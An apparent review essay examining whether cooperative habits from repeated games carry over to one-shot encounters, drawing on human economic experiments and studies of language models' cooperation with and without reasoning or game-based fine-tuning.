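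It is also unclear how much experience is needed. Peysakhovich and Rand did not vary the amount of repeated play. Stagnaro and colleagues varied the chance of inspection, but contributions and later generosity were about as high at 5% as at 20%. Even at 20%, a player who kept a point instead of contributing it lost at most 0.3 points in expected fines and 0.5 in returns from the pot, so free-riding still earned more in any single round. Participants may have become generous because they saw others contribute, rather than because contributing had earned them more. That would be a problem for the social heuristics hypothesis, in which people form habits around behaviour that benefits them. However, steady contributions may have earned participants more over ten rounds if they encouraged others to keep contributing.

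### Whether people gain generosity or lose it

Everyone in Peysakhovich and Rand's experiments played repeated games first, so their results can't show whether cooperative games made people more generous or uncooperative games made them less generous. They predicted that in countries with strong institutions, such as the United States, people who had played neither kind of game would behave like the long-game group. If so, the groups differed mostly because the short games made people more selfish.

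Engl and colleagues' results suggest the same. They measured contributions to strangers in a single-round game before and after the 20 rounds. The groups started out alike, but afterwards contributions had fallen in the comparison groups and had not changed detectably in the main groups with a rule, so the rule mainly prevented a decline. The comparison groups had also played all 20 rounds with the same three people, but their contributions during those rounds fell from more than 11 points to about 5. Repeated interaction can thus reduce cooperation in one-shot encounters if cooperation breaks down during it.

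Competitive markets may have a similar effect. Peysakhovich and Rand cite an experiment by Herz and Taubinsky (2013) in which trading under strong competitive pressure greatly reduced people's concern for fairness in a later ultimatum game, and the reduction persisted.

Experience of one-shot encounters can also make people less generous. McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018), in *Experience with anonymous interactions reduces intuitive cooperation*, had the same people play anonymous games in two sessions. Cooperation fell from the first session to the second in games where it could not benefit the player, but stayed the same in games where it could. General boredom or growing stinginess is an unlikely explanation, because either should have reduced cooperation in both kinds of game.

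McAuliffe describes the study in *Would you behave cooperatively if nobody was watching?* In the laboratory, unlike in daily life, nobody thanked participants for sharing or got angry when they kept the money. Participants shared less with strangers on their second visit and gave less of their earnings to charity. McAuliffe leaves open whether they had formed a new habit or had thought the decision through by then.

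Together, these experiments give stronger evidence for uncooperative or anonymous experience making people less generous than for cooperative experience making them more generous. This may be because cooperation had usually benefited the participants throughout their lives, so another twenty minutes of it could not add much, whereas twenty minutes of the opposite was new to them. The social heuristics hypothesis would predict this. It would also predict the reverse in places where institutions are weak and people usually gain more by defecting, with long games raising generosity and short ones changing it little. Peysakhovich and Rand proposed repeating their experiment in such places.

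### How quickly people adjust

In Peysakhovich and Rand's study, participants played the one-shot games right after the repeated ones and saw no results between decisions, so they had no chance to notice that generosity was costing them money. In other experiments, participants saw results as they played, and carry-over faded.

According to Peysakhovich and Rand, Duffy and Ochs (2009) and Fréchette and Yuksel (2013) first had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which they could benefit from cooperating, then changed the game so that they no longer could. Duffy and Ochs gave players random new partners instead of a fixed one, and Fréchette and Yuksel changed the payoffs. In both studies, cooperation dropped sharply at the change, but people still cooperated more in their first decision after it than they did later, when cooperation declined to a very low level. Cooper and Stockman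 (2011) likewise found that earlier experience had little effect on how people played a public goods game, and that any effect soon disappeared.

In the first two studies, people made most of the adjustment immediately, before seeing any results under the new conditions. This supports the view that capable agents respond to the situation they are in. The rest of the adjustment took further rounds, which looks more like a habit wearing off. Players in both studies got feedback, so the studies don't show how long such a habit would last in someone who never learned the results of their generosity.

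This slow decline matters little to a person who deals with one stranger once, because the encounter ends with the first decision. It matters more to someone who deals with many strangers in a row and sees each result. They might lose money to the first few and then stop. A language model whose weights stay fixed between conversations could not adjust this way without a record of earlier encounters, so it might repeat its first decision with every stranger.

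A short delay may also weaken carry-over. In Stagnaro and colleagues' study, participants who played the dictator game immediately after the public goods game gave 36.8% if they had faced fines and 25.2% if they had not. Among those who played the punishment game in between, the figures were 28.1% and 25.5%. The effect may have worn off within minutes, or thinking about punishment may have changed how people gave. The smaller gap could also be due to chance, since the effect's size did not differ significantly between the two orders.

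Stagnaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Nakashima, Halali and Halevy (2016) in which observers could pay to reward cooperators and penalise defectors, but only during the first half of a game. Cooperation was higher while they could do so, and remained higher in the second half. Because both halves were part of the same game, the experiment did not test whether cooperation carries over to a one-shot encounter with a stranger.

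Peysakhovich and Rand argue that even a brief effect can matter. In ordinary life, the conditions that form a habit last longer than twenty minutes. People who deal with the same colleagues and shopkeepers every day keep renewing the habit, and their dealings with strangers may be too infrequent to undo it. A habit can also have lasting effects where either cooperation or defection can sustain itself, because a generous first move may lead a group to settle on cooperation. This second argument doesn't apply to one-shot encounters, which end before any pattern can form.

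Evidence from daily life is harder to interpret. Stagnaro and colleagues asked about 2,400 Americans how much confidence they had in the police and courts, and had them play a dictator game. People with more confidence gave slightly more, but confidence accounted for less than 1% of the variation in giving. Confidence in institutions is also only a rough measure of whether someone has benefited from cooperating, and generous people may just think better of institutions. Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), cited by Peysakhovich and Rand, found less trust today among people whose ancestors came from the parts of Africa that the slave trade hit hardest. That difference has lasted for generations, so parents or institutions must have helped pass it on, which means it can't show how long a habit lasts in one person.

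Peysakhovich and Rand, Engl and colleagues, and Stagnaro and colleagues all tested people in the same sitting as the repeated games. McAuliffe and colleagues brought people back for a second visit, but the effect that persisted came from anonymous encounters, not repeated ones. It remains unknown whether a habit from repeated games would last if people went home and returned a week later.

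## Whether reasoning overrides the default

The social heuristics hypothesis holds that deliberation overrides habits. If so, deliberation should weaken carry-over. Long and short repeated games may leave people with different habits, but people who think before they act should treat strangers much the same way whichever games they played. If written reasoning works like deliberation, a language model that reasons before it answers should also be able to correct a habit that doesn't suit a one-shot encounter.

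Peysakhovich and Rand tested this prediction on the 96 participants in their first experiment, using the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question on the test has an obvious answer that is wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the obvious price for the ball is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. The 65 participants who relied more on intuition were more generous to strangers after long games than after short ones. The researchers detected no such difference among the 31 more reflective participants. If reflection had no influence on carry-over, a contrast this strong would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

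The result bears directly on carry-over because the researchers decided who played which games. But 31 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect among reflective participants. The researchers also couldn't assign people to be reflective, so high scorers may have differed in other ways, such as being better with numbers or more familiar with experiments like this one.

A good score on the reflection test doesn't show that someone thought carefully about how much to give a stranger. *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto and colleagues, 2026) compared the test with decision time, which is closer to the decision itself. In the study, 652 people chose among three ways of dividing 96 points between four players. The most equal division left the chooser with 24 points instead of a possible 30. Among people who readily see things from others' points of view, those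 who took longer to choose were slightly less generous, but there was no clear relationship among people who seldom do so. Scores on the reflection test showed no similar pattern. Decision time is an imperfect measure too, since people may be slow because they find a choice hard.

### Experiments with time limits

Other researchers have controlled how long people take to decide. In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), Rand, Greene and Nowak gave some participants in a one-shot public goods game 10 seconds to decide and made others wait at least 10 seconds. The hurried participants contributed more. Rand and colleagues later pooled 15 time-pressure studies. *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality* (Rand and Kraft-Todd, 2014) reports that the average increase in contributions in public goods games was about 7% of the money participants had to spend.

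Rand's 2016 meta-analysis, *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, combined 67 studies with 17,647 participants. As the hypothesis predicts, promoting intuition over deliberation increased cooperation by 17.3% in games where cooperating had few future consequences, but made no significant difference in games where cooperating could be in the participant's own interest.

Rand and Kraft-Todd tested the same contrast in one experiment with 963 Americans, who played a public goods game once in groups of four. In one version, the experimenters doubled all contributions, so a player got back half a cent for each cent contributed. In the other, they multiplied contributions by six, so a player got back 1.5 cents for each cent, and even a selfish player should have contributed everything. As predicted, time pressure made no difference in the second version. If deliberation merely made people avoid extreme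 choices, it should have reduced contributions there too.

But time pressure also had no significant overall effect in the version with a dilemma. It raised contributions, by 11.7 of a possible 40 cents, only among people who had never taken part in such games and who trusted the people around them more than most participants did. The hypothesis can explain this, because people who expect little from others should have no cooperative habit to override, and people who have often played one-shot games may have lost theirs. But only 15% of participants were new to such games, so this estimate comes from a small group.

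### The participants who missed the limit

In 2017, 21 research teams led by Samantha Bouwmeester published a replication of one of the 2012 experiments. Horowitz and Michalaki compare its results with the original's in *Social Heuristics Hypothesis*. The table shows how much more the hurried participants contributed than the delayed ones, in percentage points.

| | All participants | Only those who kept to the time limit |
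|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | +8.6 | +15.3 |
| Replication by 21 teams | −0.4 | +10.4 |

The replication supports the hypothesis only if we leave out the participants who missed the time limit. *Is intuition really cooperative?* (Isler, Maule and Starmer, 2018) reports that these participants made up 65.9% of the hurried group.

Leaving out participants who miss the time limit can create an effect where none exists. Suppose a third of people decide quickly and contribute 60% of their money, the rest decide slowly and contribute 45%, and time limits don't change what anyone gives. The overall average is 50%. Under time pressure, only the quick deciders meet the limit, so the participants who remain average 60%. In the delayed group, nearly everyone can wait 10 seconds, so the average stays at 50%. The exclusion produces a 10-point difference, about as large as the one in the replication.

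Rand replied that including everyone dilutes a real effect, because the time limit may not have made participants who missed it rely on intuition. If the limit affected only the third of participants who met it, a 10-point effect on them would appear as a difference of about 3.4 points overall. Correcting for dilution would enlarge the replication's estimate without changing its direction, from −0.37 points overall to about −1.1 points among those who met the limit, and would triple the margin of error. This correction makes the replication weaker evidence against the hypothesis, but not evidence for it.

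Isler and his co-authors avoided the dispute by getting about 90% of their 935 British participants to keep to the time limit. They let participants practise with the on-screen slider and withheld the game's earnings from anyone who missed the limit. With short instructions like those of the 2012 study, hurried participants contributed 7.4 percentage points more than delayed ones, and excluding participants who answered late hardly changed this. With long, analytical instructions, the difference disappeared, as the researchers had predicted, because they expected such instructions to make everyone reflect. When an interactive calculator replaced the long explanation, the difference was 4.8 points and not statistically significant.

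This result was welcome support for the hypothesis. Researchers without ties to the original group had run 12 of the 27 earlier studies that used time limits in social dilemmas, and none of those 12 had found that time pressure increased cooperation. But the new estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to 15 points.

The same three researchers then joined Simon Gächter in a much larger, preregistered project, which gave a different result. In *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* (Isler, Gächter and colleagues, 2021), 3,653 people played one of two four-player public goods games with the same possible payoffs. In one, each player could contribute up to 10 tokens to an empty common pot. In the other, the pot already held 40 tokens and each player could withdraw up to 10. A 10-second time limit had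 no detectable effect in either game. With a 5-second limit, average contributions to the empty pot did not change, but hurried players took more from the full one than players who had to wait.

The second result is a problem for the hypothesis because people who had more time in the withdrawal game left more in the pot. People might learn from daily life to help themselves from a shared supply, which would explain a selfish habit in this game. But deliberation should then leave them selfish, because withdrawing everything still earns the most in a single round. The researchers found slight evidence of the predicted pattern in the contribution game, where 4.8% of delayed players contributed nothing, compared with 0.8% of players hurried by the 5-second limit. They had not planned that comparison.

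Later meta-analyses are also less favourable than Rand's to the idea that intuition favours cooperation. *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, 2020) combined 82 experiments and found a positive effect of intuition that depended on six of them. In those six, researchers had encouraged participants to rely on emotion rather than reason, and this instruction may suggest generosity as well as discourage thought. *Altruism, fast and slow?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens, 2020) found an overall effect on altruistic behaviour close to zero.

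Giving people more time to think probably changes how they treat strangers by a few percentage points at most, and not always towards selfishness. This weakens the claim that deliberation overrides a cooperative default. It is weaker evidence about carry-over, because the time-limit experiments relied on habits participants brought from daily life and did not vary their earlier interactions. Repeated interaction may also change what people want, as Engl and colleagues' results suggest, and thinking longer would not necessarily undo that. The most direct evidence that thinking weakens carry-over is still Peysakhovich and Rand's comparison, which is based on only 96 people.

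### Language models with and without reasoning

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that GPT-4o cooperated less when prompted to reason. In a four-player public goods game, the model could keep 100 points or contribute them all and get only 50 back. It contributed in 96% of trials when asked only for a decision, but in 33% when asked to write out 15 reasoning steps first. Most of the drop came within the first five or six steps. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced cooperation by about 58%.

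Li and Shirado also compared models designed to reason at length with counterparts from the same developers, in 100 trials of each game. Each cell below gives the figure without extended reasoning first, then the figure with it.

| Models compared | Prisoner's dilemma: trials with cooperation | Public goods game: trials with a contribution | Dictator game: average share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 | 50%, 42% |
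| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96, 3 | 100, 2 | 47%, 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 | 49%, 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 100, 96 | 99, 93 | 41%, 32% |

Reasoning reduced cooperation in the OpenAI and Google models, as Rand, Greene and Nowak reported in people, but the effect was far larger. It hardly changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behavior in the two dilemmas. DeepSeek-V3 almost always defected in the prisoner's dilemma without extended reasoning, yet gave away half its points in the dictator game. A single cooperative default that reasoning overrides therefore can't describe all four developers' models.

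Reasoning had mixed effects on retaliation. In one game, the model was told that it had given its partner 50 points and received nothing in return, and it could then give up 6 points to remove 30 of the partner's. All four reasoning versions did this less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. This fits the hypothesis, since retaliation gains the model nothing in a single encounter. But in the ultimatum game, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 insisted on at least 22% of the money on average, compared with 10% for DeepSeek-V3, so it was more willing to give up money to punish a low offer.

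These games were also not clearly one-shot. Each ended after a single interaction, but the prompt described future interaction as uncertain. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating cost the model 100 points and gave its partner 200. By the argument from unequal errors, if the alternative to a single round is ten rounds with a tit-for-tat partner, cooperation is the better choice whenever the chance of those ten rounds is above

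100 / (9 × 100) = 1/9.

GPT-4o's cooperation was therefore not necessarily a mistake that reasoning should correct. The prompt's wording may have mattered a lot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated only 25% of the time when Zheng and colleagues specified a single round, though the payoffs and the rest of the prompt also differed.

### Newer models

GPT-4o and the other models in that comparison are now old, and in tests from 2026, models' behavior depended much less on reasoning. In *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash consistently defected in single rounds with reasoning on or off.

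Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested the same model at four levels of reasoning, including none. They instructed it to maximise its own points in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told it how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own. Mutual cooperation paid 2 points, mutual defection paid 1, and cooperating with a defector paid 0. If the other agent copies the model's choice with probability s and otherwise defects, cooperating earns 2s points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperation is better when s is above 50%.

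At all four reasoning levels, Gemini 3 Flash defected when the stated similarity was low and cooperated when it was high. The switch was most gradual at the low setting and sharpest at the high one. So the model could find the selfish choice without written reasoning. Extra reasoning seems to have made it follow the calculation more closely, including where the calculation favoured cooperation.

Affonso tested some models with reasoning switched on and off, though in ten-round games rather than one-shot encounters. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated between 39% and 40% of the time in both modes. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time with reasoning off and 26.5% with it on. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3, the reverse of Li and Shirado's finding. Across all 25 models, the developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than reasoning capability did.

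Models that reason can also reach opposite conclusions. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two generations of models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Some partners were generous, rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection. In the last round, defecting against a cooperator earned 7 points instead of 5, and the partner could no longer respond. The models evidently knew how long the game would last, since one of Gemini 3's explanations refers to 19 remaining rounds. The table shows how often each model cooperated with generous partners in the last round.

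| Developer | Older model without extended reasoning | Newer model with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5: 100% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 100% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 73% | Gemini 3: 61% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 72% | GPT-5.2: 0% |

If reasoning reliably exposed cooperation without a future as a mistake, all three newer models should have defected. Only GPT-5.2 always did.

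The two generations also differ in their training data, size and safety training, as de Melo and colleagues point out. A side experiment with the harmony game, in which cooperating earns more whatever the other player does, suggests how much these differences matter. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer ones always did. With their reasoning effort set to the minimum, the newer models still cooperated in every round but one. Their better grasp of the game therefore depended little on how long they reasoned before each choice.

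Differences in training also make Li and Shirado's largest contrasts harder to interpret. Developers trained o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 to reason, which may have changed how these models treat other players even before they write anything. Switching reasoning on within a single model usually made less difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figures fell by 4 to 9 percentage points, and those of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash moved by 2 points or less. The exception was GPT-4o, whose figure fell by 63 points.

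The content of GPT-4o's reasoning may explain part of that fall. The prompt gave the model no goal, and GPT-4o chose how to break the decision into steps. In one trial, the last of its five steps was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". Reasoning like this may introduce a selfish goal that the model did not have before. If so, it changes the model's aim rather than correcting a mistake.

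### Whether written reasoning is deliberation

In Bear and Rand's model, deliberation reduces cooperation in one-shot games but not in repeated games where cooperation pays. Rand's meta-analysis reported this pattern in people, but o1 did not show it. Li and Shirado had groups of four play ten rounds together. They did not say in advance how many rounds there would be, but after each round they told the models they would play again with the same group. All-o1 groups contributed only about 20% of the time throughout and earned 740 points on average, while all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932. Reasoning seems to have made o1 more likely to defect in general, rather than helping it adapt to the situation.

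Removing written reasoning does not necessarily reveal a stable intuition. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports results for four social dilemmas with reasoning turned off. In one of them, Gemma-3-12B cooperated nearly always, however much of the earlier play it could see. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 87% of the time when it could see no earlier rounds and 25% when it could see 80. With 40 rounds visible it averaged 31%, but the standard deviation between runs was 28 percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour without reasoning looks more erratic than habitual, so reasoning could make it steadier without overriding any default.

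*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) proposes a closer parallel between people and models. It treats intuition as an immediate response or a short chain of thought, and deliberation as a long one. On this account, deliberation is a learned habit rather than the work of a separate system. If so, reasoning can carry a disposition into one-shot encounters as easily as correct it. A model trained on long games might learn to write that cooperation builds trust, because that reasoning led to high scores, and then write the same about a buyer it will never meet again. A model trained on problems with a single correct answer might instead learn to look for the textbook solution, which in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect.

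A model's written reasoning may not produce its choice. De Melo and colleagues warn that a model's explanations can be rationalisations after the fact. If a model has in effect settled on cooperation before it starts writing, its reasoning will tend to justify that habit.

Even when reasoning reduces cooperation, the drop doesn't show where the cooperation came from. Li and Shirado suggest that GPT-4o's generosity comes from training on human feedback, which favours cooperative answers. Such training need not involve any repeated game. Testing whether reasoning removes a habit learned in repeated interaction requires comparing copies of a model that were trained differently. Suppose that, without reasoning, a copy trained on long games cooperates with strangers 70% of the time and a copy trained on single rounds 50%. If reasoning lowers these rates to 40% and 20%, the 20-point carry-over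 from long games remains. If it lowers them to 22% and 20%, the carry-over has almost disappeared. An experiment on only one copy would find a large fall in cooperation in both cases.

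## Whether training on games changes a model's behaviour elsewhere

Nobody appears to have trained some copies of a language model on repeated games and others on one-shot games, then compared how they treat a stranger in a single encounter. Researchers have run parts of that comparison. Piche and colleagues trained models on repeated dilemmas and tested them in those same dilemmas. Other teams tested their models on different games, moral questions or simulated markets. In several cases the training changed behaviour there too, but it is harder to tell whether repetition contributed to the change.

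### From one repeated game to others

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used reinforcement learning to fine-tune Gemma2-2b, a small open model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the first section. They wanted to write a moral value directly into the reward instead of inferring it from people's preferences between answers. They trained separate copies of the model on different rewards:

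- The selfish reward was the model's own points.
- The rule-based reward penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated.
- The collective-welfare reward was both players' points added together.

The researchers then tested the copies on four other two-player games, with new names for the actions. The collective-welfare copy cooperated almost regardless of the game or the opponent, even though this didn't always fit its training reward. In Bach or Stravinsky, for example, both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. The combined score depends on matching the partner, so a model that had learned to maximise it would adapt to what the partner tends to do. Near-constant cooperation suggests the model had learned a cruder rule, much as the first view of carry-over predicts.

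However, these were not one-shot encounters, because every prompt in the main tests included the line "You have played with this opponent before." The appendices include a few prompts without a history, but none describes a one-shot dilemma. Two have the model pick an action without giving payoffs, so neither action counts as cooperating. Another names the prisoner's dilemma but calls it repeated.

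The cruder rule may also have had little to do with cooperation. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the labels of the two actions, the trained models' behaviour reversed. We would expect this from a model that had learned to choose a particular label, or whichever label comes first, regardless of the payoffs. Such a model could look cooperative in a new game just because the new labels came in the same order as the old ones. The habit would have no effect in the sale of a second-hand bicycle, where there are no labels.

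An and Du (2026) argue in *MoralReason* that the results don't prove the model generalised, because the test games resembled the training game too closely and the training ran for too many steps.

Even if the model learned to cooperate in general, it didn't need repeated play to do so. The table shows the collective-welfare reward for a single round.

| | The partner cooperates | The partner defects |
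|---|---|---|
| The model cooperates | 6 | 4 |
| The model defects | 4 | 2 |

Cooperating raises the reward by 2 whatever the partner does. A model trained on this reward would learn to cooperate even if it met a new partner every round, or if γ, the weight on later rewards, were zero. If it then cooperated with a stranger, the explanation would be this reward rather than the length of the games.

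The rule-based reward penalises defection only after the partner has cooperated, so it doesn't cover a one-shot game in which the model and a stranger move at the same time. It would apply only if the stranger moved first, as in the trust game. Of the three rewards, only the selfish one makes cooperation depend on having further rounds, and against a tit-for-tat partner it does so only when γ is above 1/3. A test of carry-over should therefore concentrate on copies trained with the selfish reward.

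Tennant and colleagues also trained a model first on the selfish reward and then on a moral one, and the model unlearned its selfish strategy. Later training that works against a disposition learned in games can therefore undo it. The researchers didn't test whether the disposition would survive training on unrelated tasks, which developers would do more often.

### Larger models and single moral decisions

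*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) comes closer to testing single decisions after repeated play. Singh trained three larger models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a tit-for-tat partner, for up to 200 episodes. One copy of each model was rewarded only for its own points. Another also earned a reward based on whether its moves were moral, following Tennant and colleagues. A further copy was rewarded for its points and for the moral quality of its written reasoning, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

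The trained models then faced 30 short stories that each called for one decision. In one story, a poor family can't pay for a sick child's medicine while a wealthy customer waits impatiently. Singh scored each of the four possible choices for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness. The table gives the average scores, from 0 to 1, where lower is more ethical.

| What the game training rewarded | Gemma-2-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
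|---|---|---|---|
| No game training | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.086 |
| Own points | 0.046 | 0.083 | 0.069 |
| Own points and moral moves | 0.035 | 0.072 | 0.065 |
| Own points and moral reasoning | 0.032 | 0.067 | 0.072 |

The second row is the most relevant to carry-over, because those copies were trained on repeated play with a partner who returns cooperation, and they had no moral reward. If this training made models more considerate in general, all three scores should have fallen, but one hardly changed, one rose and one fell. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Singh reports 95% margins of at least 0.037 for other comparisons on the same 30 stories, and every trained model in the table differs from its untrained version by less than that.

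All the models also started near the ethical end of the scale, so they had little room to improve. The second row is evidence about the effects of a cooperative habit only if the models acquired one. As the threshold for γ implies, a model rewarded only for its own points may learn to defect even against tit-for-tat.

Singh also gave the models 200 yes-or-no questions from ETHICS, an existing test of moral judgement. The largest model answered 78.0% correctly before the game training and 77.5% after training with its own points as the reward. After training with either moral reward, it answered only 66.5% correctly, giving 23 more wrong answers than before. Singh checked that the answers were still well formed, so the training had changed the model's judgements. The moral rewards slightly raised the accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, from 81.0% to about 83%, and hardly affected Llama.

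Rewarding a large model's moves in a repeated game can worsen its answers to questions unrelated to games. This happened only with the moral rewards. Repeated play for points left the same model's answers almost unchanged.

Each of Singh's stories involves a single decision, so in that respect the study tested one-shot behaviour after training on repeated games. But the model never has to predict another character's move, so the stories don't measure trust, and most of them give it nobody to repay or punish. Singh also didn't train any copies of the model on single-round games, so even a clear change in the scores could have come from training on games in general rather than from repetition.

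### Group games and games between pairs

*Pedagogical Games*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports a larger effect outside games. The researchers fine-tuned language models on games presented only as numbers, without moral language, and rewarded them according to explicitly defined moral values. In the best case, this reduced harmful actions by 35% in interactive environments unrelated to the games. A reduction of that size would, for example, lower the rate of harmful actions from 20% to 13%.

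The reduction appeared only when the models trained on repeated public goods games whose complexity suited their ability. Training on two-player reciprocity games did not produce it.

This fits poorly with the view that repeated interaction builds a general habit of cooperation. Both kinds of training probably involved repetition, since reciprocity needs more than one move, but only one kind carried over to other settings. The kind that didn't was also closer to the process described by the social heuristics hypothesis, in which people become cooperative because particular partners return their favours.

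The pairwise games may have failed because a model can do well in them by responding to its partner's last move, a rule that doesn't apply where there is no such partner. In a public goods game, a contribution benefits everyone in the group, and a player who stops contributing to punish one free-rider also hurts the others. A model might therefore learn something closer to "avoid harming the people affected", which applies much more widely. This is a conjecture, but it fits Singh's results, where training on a pairwise game did little to improve the models' choices in the stories.

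The paper's abstract reports the effect on harmful actions but doesn't name the models or environments, and it mentions no one-shot game with a stranger. A model that causes less harm may not be more trusting. For example, it might refuse to deceive a buyer but still assume the buyer is deceiving it.

### Training without repetition

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) found, in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, that training on single decisions can also have quite far-reaching effects. This suggests that game training can spread without repetition. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a small set of artificial examples based on single-play games: the trust game, the ultimatum game and a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves after seeing the other's choice. They calculated the best choice under a given preference and trained the model on that choice and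 the reasoning behind it, rather than on human choices.

One version of the model learned to maximise its own payoff. The other learned a moral preference that also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Economists usually write such a preference with a weight κ between 0 and 1. The agent values an action at

(1 − κ) × (its points, given what the other player does) + κ × (its points if the other player did the same).

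In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, cooperating lowers the first term by 1 − κ, because defecting earns one more point whatever the other player does. It raises the second term by 2κ, because mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1. The agent therefore cooperates if 2κ > 1 − κ, or κ > 1/3. Such an agent will cooperate with a stranger it will never meet again, even if it has never played a repeated game.

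Lu and colleagues then had the models set prices in a repeated market with two sellers. The natural benchmark is the competitive price, at which neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone. Sellers who collude charge more, at the buyers' expense.

| Model | Prompt that hints at collusion | Prompt that stresses competition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without the fine-tuning | Highest prices, close to a monopoly's | Slightly above the competitive price |
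| Trained on self-interest | Moderately above the competitive price | At the competitive price |
| Trained on the moral preference | Lowest of the three, but above the competitive price | Well below the competitive price |

This effect goes from single games to repeated ones, the opposite direction to carry-over. It shows that a few single-play examples can change behaviour in a different, longer interaction. So if a model treats strangers differently after training on repeated games, we can't assume the repetition caused it.

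The moral model's low prices are surprising. Both sellers earn more when both charge high prices, so high prices are the cooperative choice between them. If the model had applied its preference only to its rival, it should have chosen the price that works best when both sellers charge it, which is a high one. Instead it priced below the competitive level. It may have weighed the buyers' interests too, or it may have learned that it was supposed to be moral and applied a general idea of fair pricing. Under either explanation, the training affected more than a single rule about how to treat the other player, and someone who knew only the training games could easily have predicted higher prices.

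The fine-tuning also affected answers to the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. Both trained versions chose to save more lives. The self-interested version reported less willingness to buy such a car if its own family would be at risk, while the moral version's answers about buying one did not depend on who the passengers were. GPT-4o without fine-tuning favoured others over itself even when personal stakes were high.

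An and Du trained Qwen-3-4B, a small open model, on moral scenarios instead of games. Each scenario had two possible actions, and the model was rewarded for choosing and reasoning according to a particular ethical theory. They then measured how well its choices matched the theory in new scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism, which judges actions by their results, and by 0.450 for an ethics of duty. The new scenarios came from the same collection as the training scenarios, so the model had to generalise less than it would from matrix games to prices. The result is further evidence that training on single decisions can teach a model a transferable way of choosing.

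A change in one-shot behaviour may also be a poor predictor of behaviour in repeated play, since Liu and colleagues found that preference or reward training moved the two behaviours in opposite directions in three of their seven games.

### Lessons that travel in the prompt

Models can also be given experience from earlier games as text. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had groups of four different models play a series of increasingly complex games. The groups played three rounds each of a two-player prisoner's dilemma, a four-player version and a public goods game, then ten rounds of a public goods game in which players could pay to punish each other. After each of the first three games, Claude Opus 4.1 read the record and wrote a short strategic lesson, which the researchers placed at the start of the players' later prompts.

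The table shows how the groups did in the ten-round game, with about 30 trials in each row.

| What came before the ten-round game | Average payoff in tokens |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 211.7 |
| The short public goods game, with its lesson | 199.0 |
| All three short games in random order, with lessons | 182.0 |
| All three short games in order of complexity, with lessons | 153.6 |
| The same three games, with generic advice instead of lessons | 251.1 |

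The full series of lessons reduced payoffs by 27.4% compared with no earlier games. The difference in the second row could be due to chance, but the one in the fourth row is much too large for that.

The models' written reasoning suggests a cause. According to the lessons, players end up defecting in three-round games. One player cited those lessons to argue that "preemptive defection from Round 1 is the dominant strategy" in the ten-round game, although a longer game with punishment gives players more reason to cooperate. Madmoun and Lahlou call this learned pessimism and found it in 62% of the reasoning they examined from the full series. It appeared in less than 5% of the reasoning from players given generic advice such as "Consider your options carefully".

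The models learned a conclusion that was right for shorter games and wrongly applied it to a longer one. This is the reverse of trusting a stranger out of habit. It resembles the human experiments, in which uncooperative games seemed to reduce generosity more readily than cooperative ones increased it. But the mechanism differs, because the models had the lesson in front of them and cited it, whereas the human participants had only their own experience.

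Payoffs are an imperfect measure of cooperation in this game because punishment destroys tokens. In another part of the study, letting players send each other one word raised contributions from 48% to 71% but reduced payoffs from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens, because players who signalled that they would cooperate became targets. Groups with lessons moved to defection faster than groups without them, so less cooperation probably caused at least part of their loss. But Madmoun and Lahlou report a cooperation rate of 0% for both the full series and the version with generic advice, even though their payoffs differ by almost 100 tokens, so it is unclear what that rate measures.

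Groups that received the generic advice earned 39 tokens more than groups with no earlier games, even though the advice told them nothing about the earlier games. Small changes to a prompt can therefore have a large effect on results in this game. The comparison between lessons and generic advice still shows that the content of the lessons caused the harm, because both groups had played the same games.

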